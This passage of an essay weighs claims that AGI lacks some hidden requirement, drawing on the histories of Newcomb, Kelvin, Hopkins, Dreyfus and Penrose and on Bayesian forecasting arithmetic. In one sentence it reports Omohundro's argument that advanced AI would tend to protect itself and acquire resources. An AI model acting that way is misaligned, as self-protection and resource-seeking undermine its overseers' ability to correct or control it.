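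Some of the claims that still stand have had little time to be proved wrong. LeCun's remark about robots is two months old, and even a company run by people takes years to reach a billion dollars in revenue. Text models are much quicker to improve and test than robots, so we should expect claims about text to be disproved first even if all the claims are equally wrong.

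## Earlier appeals to an unknown ingredient in science and engineering

Scientists and engineers appealed to missing ingredients long before anyone argued about AI. Sometimes the ingredient was real, but in other cases an inventor succeeded without it. Later retellings tend to make the people who were wrong sound sillier than they were, so it helps to read what people wrote at the time.

### Newcomb and the flying machine

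In September 1901 Simon Newcomb, one of the most respected astronomers in America, wrote in *Is the Airship Coming?* that a flying vehicle able to carry even one man wherever he liked "requires the discovery of some new metal or some new force". He repeated the argument in a chapter of his 1906 book, *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*, writing, "We want a great discovery, not a great invention." In his most quoted sentence, also from that chapter, he said it was as well demonstrated as any physical fact could be that "no possible combination of known substances, known forms of machinery" and known forces would let people fly long distances. Most of the chapter comes from an October 1903 article, eight weeks before the Wright brothers' first powered flight, but that sentence may have been added later. The 1901 wording is therefore safer evidence of what he thought before they flew.

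Newcomb argued that doubling every dimension of a flying machine multiplies its weight by eight (2³) but its wing area by only four (2²). A watchmaker might build a tiny flyer that could carry a button, but each larger copy would have less wing area for its weight, and Newcomb doubted that a copy big enough to carry a man would get off the ground.

The law is correct, but it compares machines of the same design, and Newcomb's use of it left out speed. Lift grows with the square of the speed, so a machine twice as large in each dimension can support eight times the weight by flying about 1.4 times as fast (4 × 1.4² ≈ 8). Newcomb noted in the same chapter that a wing can bear any weight if it moves fast enough, but he couldn't see how the pilot would slow down and land. The Wrights had by then landed gliders hundreds of times. They made their powered flights with wood, cloth, wire and a petrol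 engine of about twelve horsepower. In 1911, when Harry Atwood flew from St Louis to New York, Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* recalled that Newcomb had dismissed such machines only a few years earlier.

Newcomb also had a biological requirement in mind. He wrote that birds use "a kind of force which is peculiar to the animal creation", the action of nerves on muscle, and no machine had anything like it. He was right about birds, but aircraft turned out not to need that force.

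### Kelvin and the Sun

In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, estimated how long the Sun could have been shining. Ordinary burning would have used up its fuel in a few thousand years. The only adequate source of energy he knew was gravity, since matter heats up as it falls together. With modern figures, a rough version of the calculation is:

GM²/RL ≈ (3.8 × 10⁴¹ joules) / (3.8 × 10²⁶ joules per second) ≈ 10¹⁵ seconds ≈ 30 million years

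Here G is the gravitational constant, M and R are the Sun's mass and radius, and L is the energy it gives off each second. Thomson allowed for a higher figure than this formula gives because the Sun is denser in the middle. In the essay, reprinted in *Popular Lectures and Addresses*, he thought it "most probable" that the Sun had lit the Earth for less than 100 million years and "almost certain" that it had done so for less than 500 million.

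Kelvin then said that people could not expect many million more years of sunlight "unless sources now unknown to us are prepared in the great storehouse of creation". His exception was about the future, but it would apply to the past as well. The unknown source was nuclear fusion, which turns hydrogen into helium and has kept the Sun shining for about 4.6 billion years. MacTutor's *Kelvin on the sun* points out that he could not have found the right theory before physicists discovered the structure of the atom.

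In 1862 there was little evidence against Thomson's limit. Charles Darwin had guessed that the erosion of one valley in southern England took about 300 million years, but he soon withdrew the figure. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Kelvin, Wenner, and the Ages of the Sun and the Earth*, the discovery of radioactivity later put the best calculations of the Earth's age in question. It also gave scientists a way to date rocks, and by 1907 they had dated some to over a billion years old. Gravity couldn't have kept the Sun shining for that long, so there was now a good case for an unknown source of energy, decades before physicists worked out the details of fusion.

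This source had powered the Sun all along, and physicists lacked only an explanation. An engineer who can't explain what a trained network does may also lack only an explanation, rather than an ingredient the network needs.

### Hopkins's rats

Hopkins (1929) recalls in his Nobel lecture, *The Earlier History of Vitamin Research*, that in 1881 a researcher named Lunin fed mice a mixture of all the then-known constituents of milk. The mice died, and Lunin concluded that milk must also contain small amounts of unknown substances essential to life. Hardly anyone followed this up. Lunin had used only six mice and had not recorded how much they ate, and his remark was easy to miss in a paper about mineral salts. In 1900 most nutrition researchers still thought that an animal needed only enough energy, some protein and the right minerals.

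The biochemist Frederick Gowland Hopkins did the experiment properly. Hopkins, in *Feeding Experiments Illustrating the Importance of Accessory Factors in Normal Dietaries* (1912), fed young rats on purified milk protein, starch, sugar, lard and salts. He gave half of them a little milk as well, never more than about 4% of the solid food in his main experiments. In one experiment he used sixteen males in two matched groups of eight, and moved the milk from one group to the other on the eighteenth day. Their average weights in grams were:

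| Group | Start | Day 18 | Day 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk for the first 18 days only | 44.4 | 74.6 | 72.2 |
| Milk from day 18 only | 44.6 | 48.1 | 76.2 |

In most of his experiments, Hopkins weighed the food to check whether the rats without milk were eating too little. When they stopped growing, they were still eating enough for normal growth, and their appetite fell only afterwards. He served the milk separately, before the main meal, so it couldn't have made the rest of the food taste better. Milk at least doubled the rate of growth in rats that ate at most 11% more, whereas raising the ration by a third failed to double it. Protein-free extracts of yeast and milk had a similar effect, which ruled out a difference in protein as the cause.

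Hopkins had tried to isolate the substance and failed. In 1921 Marshall wrote in *A Review of Certain Experimental Findings upon the Accessory Food Factors* that nobody had yet worked out what these factors were chemically, though their importance to health was well established. Chemists obtained the first pure crystals of a vitamin, B1, in 1926.

A requirement can be well supported before anyone identifies it. Hopkins showed that the known ingredients were insufficient even when his rats had plenty of them, that adding a source of the unknown ingredient restored growth, and that removing it stopped growth again.

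Even this evidence had limits. There turned out to be several vitamins, and this misled Hopkins in 1910, when he tested a large batch of yeast extract on rats. Their fat came from lard, though he had used butter in earlier work. The extract seemed useless, so he threw it away. He later realised that the rats had probably been failing because the lard lacked vitamins A and D. The results also concerned rats, which make their own vitamin C, while people must get it from food. Similarly, a machine may not need something that a human thinker can't do without.

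### Whether AI has an experiment like this

Nobody has produced similar evidence that general intelligence has a biological requirement. A comparable experiment would show that a machine with ample amounts of every known ingredient fails, succeeds when a source of the missing biological function is added, and fails again when that source is removed.

Damasio's patients fit part of the pattern because losing their bodily signals harmed their decisions, but they were people, not machines. The experiments with neurons in a dish added living tissue to a machine, but ordinary programs could already do the tasks, so the tissue did not fix a failure.

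The closest match is the Tufts robot study, in which models that failed at larger versions of the Tower of Hanoi did better with a symbolic planner. Researchers could remove and restore the planner repeatedly. But the planner is software, so the study is evidence for a missing ingredient that a computer can supply.

A machine's failures may also come from too little data or computing power rather than a missing ingredient. Hopkins had to show that more of the same food would not have been enough. Similarly, a critic of AI would have to show that the same system, given much more data and computing power, levels off well short of a person's performance. Even a clear plateau wouldn't show that the missing ingredient was biological.

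Hopkins's work also suggests a better argument for the critics than most of them have made. His rats kept growing slowly on a commercial milk protein because it contained traces of the vitamins. Similarly, language models learn from text that people wrote, so perhaps they succeed by absorbing the products of a human ability that they lack. If so, models trained without human material should do much worse, and models should stop improving once they have exhausted it. AlphaZero is evidence against this idea in chess, which it learned without any human games. The question is open for most other skills, but researchers could test it.

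### Dreyfus and know-how

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the best-known early claim that AI lacked an ingredient. He published it in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, and expanded it in his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*. The programs of the time followed explicit rules for handling symbols, but Dreyfus argued that people mostly don't. He said people notice what matters without checking everything, tolerate ambiguity, and respond to a whole situation at once. According to *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025), an essay that argues against AGI, he drew on the philosopher Martin Heidegger, for whom skilled coping involves responding immediately, without deliberate reasoning.

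Dreyfus was writing against very confident predictions. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. No computer beat the world champion in a match until 1997. But Dreyfus had also emphasized how badly computers played chess, and in 1967 he lost a game to a program called Mac Hack.

Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) assessed his report in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. They were impressed that an outsider had been right so often, and for the right reasons. He had foreseen that the optimism of 1965 would fade and that ambiguity and context would give programs serious trouble. His mistake was to treat these difficulties as signs of a limit on what AI could do. He didn't expect AI researchers to find new methods. By 2014, computers had won at chess and at the quiz show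 *Jeopardy!*, which is full of wordplay.

The same study looked at four other cases. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field its name, expected ten people to make a significant advance on at least one of its central problems in one summer. Although they were the leading experts, their prediction was less accurate than Dreyfus's. Volunteers who checked Ray Kurzweil's 1999 forecasts for 2009 judged fewer than half of them correct. The other two cases were Searle's Chinese room and Steve Omohundro's argument that advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. Armstrong and his colleagues concluded that experts are generally overconfident about AI and that almost every prediction needs wider margins of error.

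Since then, neural networks that learn from examples have acquired a good deal of the know-how that Dreyfus said programs lacked, including some of the skill of driving. He had found a real gap in the programs of his day, and software running on digital computers has filled much of it. In 1988, he and his brother Stuart gave neural networks a better chance of success than rule-based programs, but suspected that the networks would also fail unless they shared human needs and bodies.

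### Penrose and Gödel's theorem

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent, mechanical set of rules for proving statements of arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, provided the rules cover enough arithmetic. He constructed a statement that amounts to "These rules cannot prove this statement." If the rules could prove it, they would contradict themselves. Consistent rules therefore can't prove it, which makes it true.

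Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used this to argue that minds are not machines. Any consistent machine that can do simple arithmetic has a statement of this sort that it can't produce as true, Lucas argued, yet we can see that it is true. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the idea in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). As *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* sets it out, the argument goes roughly like this:

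1. Suppose a program M produces exactly the statements that an ideal human mathematician could establish, within a certain class of statements about arithmetic.
2. If M never produces a falsehood, there is a true statement in that class, G, that M never produces.
3. The mathematician can see that M never produces a falsehood, and can therefore see that G is true.
4. So the mathematician can establish something that M can't, which contradicts step 1.

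M could have been any program, so no program does what the mathematician does. The brain is a physical object, and Penrose thinks a computer could in principle simulate all the known physics that might matter to it. So if the brain does something no computer can, it must use physics that nobody has discovered yet.

Most replies concern step 3. One is that mathematicians make mistakes. Gottlob Frege, a great logician, spent years building a system that Bertrand Russell found in 1902 to be contradictory. Penrose answers that people can correct such errors by thinking harder. But a program can also revise its work, and to reach G the mathematician has to know that no errors remain.

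Another reply is that Gödel's theorem doesn't fully support step 3. Anyone can prove that *if* M never errs, then G is true, and so can a computer. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that M never errs. If M described a human mind, it might be so long and complicated that nobody could ever check it. Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, and we may be no more able to establish ours.

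The philosopher C. H. Whiteley made a similar point in 1962 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everyone else can see that the sentence is true, but Lucas contradicts himself if he asserts it, and this difference is hardly evidence that everyone else has a non-mechanical mind.

*Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (Chalmers, 1995) discusses a second argument in *Shadows of the Mind*, which most critics had ignored and which Chalmers considers more interesting than the first. In it, the mathematician supposes "I am M" and derives a contradiction. Chalmers thinks the contradiction comes from a different assumption, that we can know our own reasoning to be free of error. He argues that this assumption causes trouble even for a mind that isn't a computer.

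I think these replies refute the proof, but they don't show that Penrose's conclusion is false. Even a sound version would have little bearing on AGI defined by performance, because the program in step 1 has to match an ideal mathematician exactly, and no real mathematician does that. A review in Plus Magazine notes that Penrose treats mind, consciousness, thinking and intelligence largely as synonyms, which makes it easy to apply a conclusion about one to the others.

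Still, Penrose does much more than claim that something is missing. He says the unknown ingredient goes beyond anything a program can compute. If he were right, every program would lack it. He also says where to look for it. He and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff proposed that the relevant events take place in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells, when gravity causes delicate quantum states to collapse. When critics attacked this proposal, Penrose defended the logic and physics, and Hameroff defended the biology.

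The proposal was specific enough for other physicists to check. In 2000 Max Tegmark calculated that quantum states in microtubules would last no more than about 10⁻¹³ seconds, whereas a nerve cell takes around a thousandth of a second to fire. Hameroff and two colleagues disputed his assumptions and calculated a time up to a billion times longer, though still only a tenth of a millisecond. In 2020 an underground experiment in Italy did not find the faint radiation that the simplest theory of gravitational collapse predicts. Penrose's own version doesn't predict that radiation, so this result doesn't rule it out, but few physicists or neuroscientists accept it.

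### Why famous mistakes mislead

People often tell Newcomb's story as a warning to sceptics. In a mailing-list discussion called *Newcomb's paper*, William Beaty concludes that no disproof based on theory alone is "100% trustworthy". That is true, but it doesn't tell us how much to trust such a disproof. Reading a list of experts who wrongly said "impossible" may lead someone to think that such experts are usually wrong.

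The list can't support that conclusion, because people are more likely to remember mistaken claims of impossibility than correct ones. We remember Newcomb's verdict on flying because aircraft exist. An expert who correctly says that a machine won't work is forgotten along with the machine. Suppose experts make 1,000 claims of impossibility and 100 turn out to be wrong. If people remember 90% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones, they remember 90 of each. Half the claims they remember are wrong, compared with a tenth of all the claims made.

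Newcomb's writings also contain correct claims that the anecdote almost never mentions. In 1901 he mocked a attempt funded by Congress to make rain in Texas by setting off dynamite. He also pointed out that mathematicians had proved it impossible to square the circle, that is, to construct a square equal in area to a given circle with only a ruler and compasses. In the book, he called it futile to build a balloon out of a thin shell with the air pumped out, because no known material could stand the pressure, and nobody has flown one yet.

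Newcomb also saw a selection problem in the opposing argument. He warned that "We have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible" is bad reasoning about a wonder that people have long sought and never found. He expected flight to end the same way as squaring the circle, another ancient problem that no one had solved. He was wrong about flight, but right that past successes with other problems couldn't settle whether it was possible.

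Successful appeals to an unknown ingredient are also better remembered than failed ones. Urbain Le Verrier predicted an unseen planet because the known ones couldn't account for the orbit of Uranus, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune almost exactly where he said. He later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers searched for it for decades, but it doesn't exist. Einstein's theory of gravity explained the orbit in 1915 without adding anything to the solar system. Le Verrier had good evidence both times that the known planets were insufficient, but far more people have heard of Neptune than of Vulcan.

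The cases of Newcomb, Kelvin, Hopkins, Dreyfus and Penrose are no better as a sample, since each is well known because it is striking. The five predictions that Armstrong and his colleagues studied have the same problem, since the researchers chose them for their fame. To get a usable rate, someone would have to collect claims without regard to how they turned out, for example by taking every claim of impossibility from thirty years of an engineering journal. They would also need a rule for counting Newcomb, whose record could be counted as one failure or as three successes and a failure.

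## How far progress should lower belief in a hidden requirement

Nobody knows reliably how often claims of impossibility have proved true, but a forecaster can still use Bayesian updating to work out how much a new result should change her belief. She starts with a probability for the claim that some hidden requirement blocks AGI on present foundations. When a result comes in, she estimates how likely it was if the claim is true and how likely it was if the claim is false. The likelihood ratio is the first estimate divided by the second.

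Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023), in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, write the rule in terms of odds:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 50% means odds of 1 to 1, and 80% means 4 to 1. A likelihood ratio above 1 raises belief in the claim, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

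### When a lack of evidence counts

Both sides of the AGI debate appeal to a lack of evidence. Optimists say nobody has shown that anything is missing, and critics say nobody has built AGI. Logic textbooks call this an argument from ignorance and usually treat it as a fallacy. A typical example is the claim that ghosts exist because nobody has proved they don't. Oaksford and Hahn (2004) argued in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* that the textbook examples are "not unsound but simply weak", and that other arguments of the same form can be good.

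*A Normative Theory of Argument Strength* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2006) discusses a drug that people call safe because nobody has seen it do any harm. The strength of this argument depends on how well the drug was tested. Suppose the drug starts with a 50% chance of being toxic. If a thorough trial would detect harm from 90% of toxic drugs and give a false alarm for 5% of safe ones, a clean result lowers the chance of toxicity to about 10%. If a careless trial would detect only 10% of toxic drugs, with the same rate of false alarms, a clean result lowers it only to about 49%.

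Failing to find evidence for a claim counts against it only when that evidence was more likely to turn up if the claim was true than if it was false (Stephens, 2011, *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*). A lack of bear tracks in the snow around a cabin is evidence that no bear has visited, but not if nobody looked outside or if a friend staying in the cabin likes to cover up bear tracks.

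Nobody has shown that anything is missing from present AI, but this is evidence against a gap only to the extent that someone would have shown one by now if it existed. Hopkins could detect an unidentified ingredient because milk supplied it, but critics of AI have found nothing comparable to add to a machine. Suppose a real gap had only a 10% chance of being discovered so far. Then there was a 90% chance of no discovery if there is a gap, and roughly a 100% chance if there isn't, so a 50% belief in a gap should fall only to 47%.

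Some of the search also happens in secret, so outsiders may not see what it finds. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks that models learn far less efficiently than people and that some principle of machine learning would fix this. According to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025), he has theories about the principle but won't discuss them in detail. A company that identified a missing ingredient would have good commercial reasons to keep it secret.

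Critics point out that nobody has built AGI, though anyone who agrees with Jensen Huang that AGI has arrived will reject that premise. How strongly this failure supports a hidden requirement depends on how soon we should have expected success. Failure was certain if something blocks AGI, but it may have been likely even if nothing does. If researchers with nothing in their way had a 10% chance each year since the Dartmouth workshop in 1956, the chance of seventy straight failures was about 0.06% (0.9⁷⁰), so those failures would be strong evidence of a block. But Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, prefers a chance of about 1 in 300 for the first year, falling slightly with each failure. That makes the chance of seventy straight failures about 81% without a block, so someone who began with a 50% belief in a block should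 raise it only to 55%.

It rises even less, to 52%, if the count starts in 2000, another date Davidson considers. He finds that the failure matters more if you count researchers or computing power instead of years, because both have grown quickly.

### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster starts with a 50% probability that something blocks AGI, and AI then succeeds at five things that people had doubted it could do. She judges that each success had a 90% chance if nothing blocks AGI and a 60% chance if something does. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.9, or 2/3. A single success lowers the odds of a block from 1 to 1 to 2 to 3, a probability of 40%.

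If the five successes are independent, she multiplies the odds by 2/3 five times:

(2/3)⁵ = 32/243 ≈ 0.13

Odds of 0.13 to 1 are a probability of about 12%. After the same five results, someone who started at 90% would be at 54%, and someone who started at 10% would be at about 1%. All three people would lower their estimates substantially but still disagree.

Failures weigh more than successes in this example. A failure had a 40% chance if something blocks AGI and a 10% chance if nothing does, so it multiplies the odds by four and more than cancels three successes. With four successes and one failure, the forecaster would be at 44% instead of 12%. A list of AI's successes is therefore a poor basis for an update unless it also includes the tasks AI has failed at, such as housework in an unfamiliar home.

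The 60% is a guess, and critics can reasonably say it is too low. Developers train their models with public tests in mind, and The Decoder reports that Sutskever suspects researchers often tailor training to particular benchmarks without intending to. A system that lacked something essential might therefore still do well on these tests. If each success had an 80% chance despite a block, five independent successes would lower the forecaster's belief only to 36%.

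### Five results or one

The calculation also assumes that one success doesn't make the next more likely, beyond what the forecaster has already allowed for. If the five results are one result repeated, she should count them once, and her belief falls only to 40%. Five mathematics tests that the same model passes in the same month are close to being one result.

Scores on AI benchmarks tend to rise together. Epoch AI compared how seventeen benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, found an average correlation of 0.79 across twelve benchmarks, and a single underlying score accounted for 79% of the variation. But with the best-fitting statistical methods, several underlying scores predicted a model's result on a further benchmark slightly better than one did.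 So the tests overlap heavily but aren't interchangeable. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.04 between a coding test and a test of difficult general knowledge, though some of its comparisons may involve as few as five models.

These figures partly reflect the passage of time. Epoch AI points out that a model from 2019 will do worse than one from 2025 on almost any test, so including both makes the tests seem to agree more. The figures also differ slightly from what the forecaster needs to know, which is how much one success should have led her to expect the next, both if there is a block and if there isn't.

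The careful way to find out is to estimate the chance of each new result given all the earlier ones. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), which describes a forecasting system built on a language model, uses a shortcut called tempering, which raises each likelihood to a power below 1 to weaken its effect. With a power of one half, the five successes multiply the odds by (2/3)^2.5, or about 0.36, and belief falls to 27%. A power of one fifth gives 40%, the same as a single result. The arithmetic doesn't determine the right power for AI progress, but 12% is too low if the successes overlap as much as the benchmarks do.

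A forecaster would learn more from a robot tidying an unfamiliar kitchen than from a sixth success in mathematics, because the first five did little to make the robot's success likely.

### Claims that rule nothing out

Suppose a critic says that a hidden requirement blocks AGI but never says which earlier successes it would prevent. The forecaster then has no reason to think any of the successes before AGI less likely if the critic is right. She gives each one a 90% chance whether or not the requirement exists, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Her belief in the requirement stays at 50% however many of these successes she sees, and would change only if AGI itself were achieved.

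If a system was equally likely to succeed at a task whether or not the claim is true, its success can't lower belief in the claim, but its failure can't raise it either. For example, if success had a 90% chance in both cases, failure had a 10% chance in both. A critic who dismisses GPT-6 Astra's success at unfamiliar puzzle games as irrelevant can't then cite a robot's trouble with the Tower of Hanoi as confirmation.

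The two always go together. In the worked example, the forecaster should give the next success a 75% chance, halfway between 60% and 90%. A success would lower her belief in a block to 40%, and a failure would raise it to 80%. The average, weighted by how likely each outcome is, is exactly where she started:

0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 80% = 50%

A critic can gain from failures only by agreeing to lose something from successes.

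Whether progress counts against Sutskever's position depends on the kind of progress. In November 2025 he wrote that scaling would keep bringing improvements, but that "something important" would still be missing. Continued improvement is no evidence against this, since he expected it. But in the interview that prompted the remark, he had been more specific, pointing to how efficiently people learn. If scaling alone produced a model that could learn new skills as quickly as a person, that would be strong evidence against his view.

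### The last step

Some critics have a principled reason to expect success on everything short of AGI. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) revives Hubert Dreyfus's warning about the "first-step fallacy", the assumption that every improvement in AI is a step towards general intelligence. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

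A critic can hold that a requirement is essential for general intelligence but irrelevant to every task tested so far. Each success was then equally likely with or without a block, so both likelihoods are 90% and belief in the block should stay at 50%. This position is coherent and no amount of progress on earlier steps refutes it, but the critic needs to say which step is the last.

Comparisons with reaching the moon are persuasive because we already know the limits of the methods that fail. Brooks argues in *An Analogy For The State Of AI* that we can't estimate how hard human-level intelligence will be, because we don't know what technology it needs, but that we can be sure nobody will fly to the moon on winged aircraft. We are sure because wings need air, which also tells us roughly how high an aircraft can go. Someone who understands this can watch planes set altitude records without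 changing her mind. A critic who makes the same argument about language models should be able to say where their progress will stop.

The arithmetic is different for a critic who believes in a block but doesn't know where it is. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) analyses a search for a letter that has an 80% chance of being in a desk with eight drawers. After four empty drawers, the chance that the letter is in the desk has fallen to 67%, but the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen from 10% to 17%.

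Suppose the path to AGI has ten stages, there is a 50% chance of a block, and nothing else can stop progress. The table compares a block equally likely to be at any stage with one that could only be at the last.

| Stages passed | Any stage: chance of a block | Any stage: chance that it is at the next one | Last stage only: chance of a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% | 50% |
| 5 | 33% | 7% | 50% |
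| 9 | 9% | 9% | 50% |

Each time AI passes a stage, a critic who doesn't know where the block is should become less confident that it exists, but should think AI slightly more likely to fail the next stage. The critic can remain 50% confident throughout by placing the block at the last stage, but only if they expect AI to pass the other nine.

Few well-known critics expected AI to fail only at the last step. LeCun thought that a model would never learn everyday physics from text, and Landgrebe and Smith thought that machines would fail at conversation. People who predicted early failures may respond to the successes by predicting failure only at the last step, but this revised claim is less probable than the original one was.

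Suppose the forecaster's original 50% consisted of 40% for a requirement whose absence also hampers ordinary tasks and 10% for one whose absence matters only at the last step. After five independent successes, with the same likelihoods as before, the 40% falls to 8% and the 10% rises to 15%. Her total belief in a hidden requirement drops from 50% to 23%, most of it now for a last-step requirement. The critic is right that the successes have not ruled out a last-step requirement, but it was unlikely at the start and remains so at 15%.

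A critic who wants more than this has to commit to a point that progress will not pass, as Byrnes did by ruling out a $1 billion-a-year company built by a language model alone. Suppose that such a company has a 1% chance of appearing by some agreed date if he is right that a block exists, and a 50% chance if he is wrong. If the company appeared by then, a forecaster who had put the chance of a block at 50% would lower it to 2%, a larger drop than all five successes in the worked example produced together. If it didn't, she would raise it to 66%.

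## Turning a possible missing requirement into a forecast

A forecaster who sees a 50% chance that AI lacks some hidden requirement still has no date for AGI. The requirement may not exist. If it does, engineers might find it next year or in 2090, or supply it without noticing. She can allow for all of this by estimating the chance of AGI by a given date twice, once assuming that nothing is missing and once assuming that something is, and taking a weighted average:

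P(AGI by the date) = (1 − h) × P(AGI by the date if nothing is missing) + h × P(AGI by the date if something is missing)

h is the probability that something is missing, meaning that AGI needs more than larger and steadily improved versions of present systems. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has an 80% chance of arriving by the end of 2035 if nothing is missing and a 30% chance if something is. With h at 50%, her forecast is 55%. With h at 90%, it is 35%.

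Critics usually argue about h and say little about the chance of AGI by 2035 if a requirement is missing, though that chance matters just as much. If it were 5% instead of 30%, the overall forecast of someone with h at 90% would drop from 35% to about 13%. So even someone who is nearly sure that something is missing has to estimate how long it will take to find.

### A forecast of less than one in a thousand

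The November 2025 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, which argued that AI learns too slowly, put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at significantly less than 0.1%, and possibly below 0.01%.

Suppose AGI had a 50% chance of arriving by then if nothing was missing, and let h be the probability that something is missing. Even if AGI had no chance with something missing, a forecast below 0.1% requires (1 − h) × 50% to be less than 0.1%, so h has to be above 99.8%. For a forecast below 0.01%, h has to be above 99.98%.

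The author could argue that 50% is too high. The essay mentions obstacles besides missing ideas, such as the electricity needed for further scaling, and the author expects an AGI to learn as efficiently as a person, which many definitions don't require. But if the chance with nothing missing were only 5%, h would still have to be above 98%.

Being sure that something is missing doesn't justify a forecast below 0.1% either. When h is close to 100%, the forecast is almost the same as the chance that engineers find the missing piece and use it in time, so that chance must also be below 0.1%. The essay admits that nobody knows whether the necessary research will take a few years or more than a century. That uncertainty supports a wide range of dates but is a poor reason for odds of a thousand to one against AGI in the next seven years. One of the essay's main pieces of evidence, that language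 models had never produced a correct new idea, was out of date six months later.

### Allowing for a flawed proof

A proof that AGI is impossible seems to justify a forecast of zero. But a proof gives the probability of an event only on the assumption that the proof is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, make this point about scientific reports on possible catastrophes. If X is the event and A means that the argument is sound, then:

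P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

This has the same form as the formula for a missing requirement. In the paper's example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is seriously flawed and, if it is, a one in a thousand chance of the catastrophe. The reader's estimate should then be just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's. When a report calls X impossible, P(X | A) is zero, but P(X) is usually above zero because the report could be wrong.

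Serious flaws in published papers are not rare. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. A check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in roughly 11% of the statistical results, though most were rounding or copying errors.

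They suggest estimating separately whether the background theory is adequate, whether the model fits the case, and whether the calculations are correct. For the Ingenia theorem, which says that nobody can feasibly learn human-like behaviour from data, the theory is that no fast method exists for NP-hard problems. The model is the assumption that a result about arbitrary data applies to human behaviour, which is where Guerzhoy found the fault. A forecaster might give the theory 99%, the model 20% and the calculations 95%:

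0.99 × 0.20 × 0.95 ≈ 19%

If we generously assume that a sound theorem would rule out AGI altogether, and that she would otherwise forecast 55% by 2035, her forecast should fall to 81% of 55%, or about 45%. Checking the proof by computer could raise the 95% almost to 100%, but it wouldn't affect the 20%, because a proof can be valid even if its data don't resemble anything people do.

The same correction applies to people who are almost certain that AGI is coming. If someone's model gives a 99.9% chance of AGI by 2035, the chance that the model is wrong matters far more than the remaining 0.1%. A small chance of error hardly changes a forecast of about 50%.

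### How long a missing piece might take

"Lindy's law" is a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. In May 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander, in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, applied it to the claim that AGI needs a new paradigm. The transformer design behind language models had appeared nine years earlier, so he expects an equally important advance in about nine more years.

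The reasoning assumes that we are at a random point in the gap between two great advances. There is then a 25% chance that we are in the last quarter of the gap. If so, the nine years so far make up at least three quarters of it, and at most three years remain. In general, if the last comparable advance was *a* years ago, the chance that the next one comes within *t* years is:

t / (t + a)

If *a* is 9, the chance is 25% after three years and 50% after nine. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, *a* is 16, and the chance reaches 25% after about five years. He concludes that people who think AGI needs a new paradigm can't use that belief to place AGI in the indefinite future.

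He treats these figures as an upper limit on the wait. Good ideas may get harder to find, but there are now far more AI researchers, and AI can help them. A new idea should also produce results sooner. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, and companies spent most of that time building up computing power that they now have.

Another of Alexander's arguments suggests a longer wait. He says AI companies won't risk pursuing new paradigms while language models keep improving. If so, fewer people are looking for the next paradigm than you'd expect from the size of the field, at least until progress stalls.

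The formula is also less informative than its precise results suggest. Alexander's list of landmarks has nothing between the multi-layer perceptron, an early kind of neural network, in 1967 and deep learning in 2010. Someone using the formula in 1976 would have given a 50% chance of another landmark by 1985, but the next one came 25 years after that. This doesn't refute the formula, which gave a 21% chance of waiting at least that long. The formula now gives a 10% chance that the next advance as large as the transformer is more than 81 years away.

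The forecast depends on the choice of *a*. A critic might think that AGI needs an idea as basic as those of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, and that nothing since has been as important. Then *a* is 70, and the chance reaches 25% only after 23 years. If AGI instead needs three more independent advances, each as hard to find as the transformer, the chance of finding all three is 0.5³, or 12.5%, within nine years and under 2% within three.

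A critic who can't identify the missing requirement can't say how large it is either, so a forecaster should spread the probability over several sizes. If she puts half her weight on *a* = 9 and half on *a* = 70, her chance of the missing advance arriving by the end of 2035 is the average of 50% and 11%, or about 31%. The table combines these chances with guesses of 50%, 80% and 95% for how likely AGI would be if nothing were missing.

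| AGI by the end of | Nothing missing | Something missing | h = 10% | h = 50% | h = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 50% | 18% | 47% | 34% | 21% |
| 2035 | 80% | 31% | 75% | 55% | 36% |
| 2045 | 95% | 45% | 90% | 70% | 50% |

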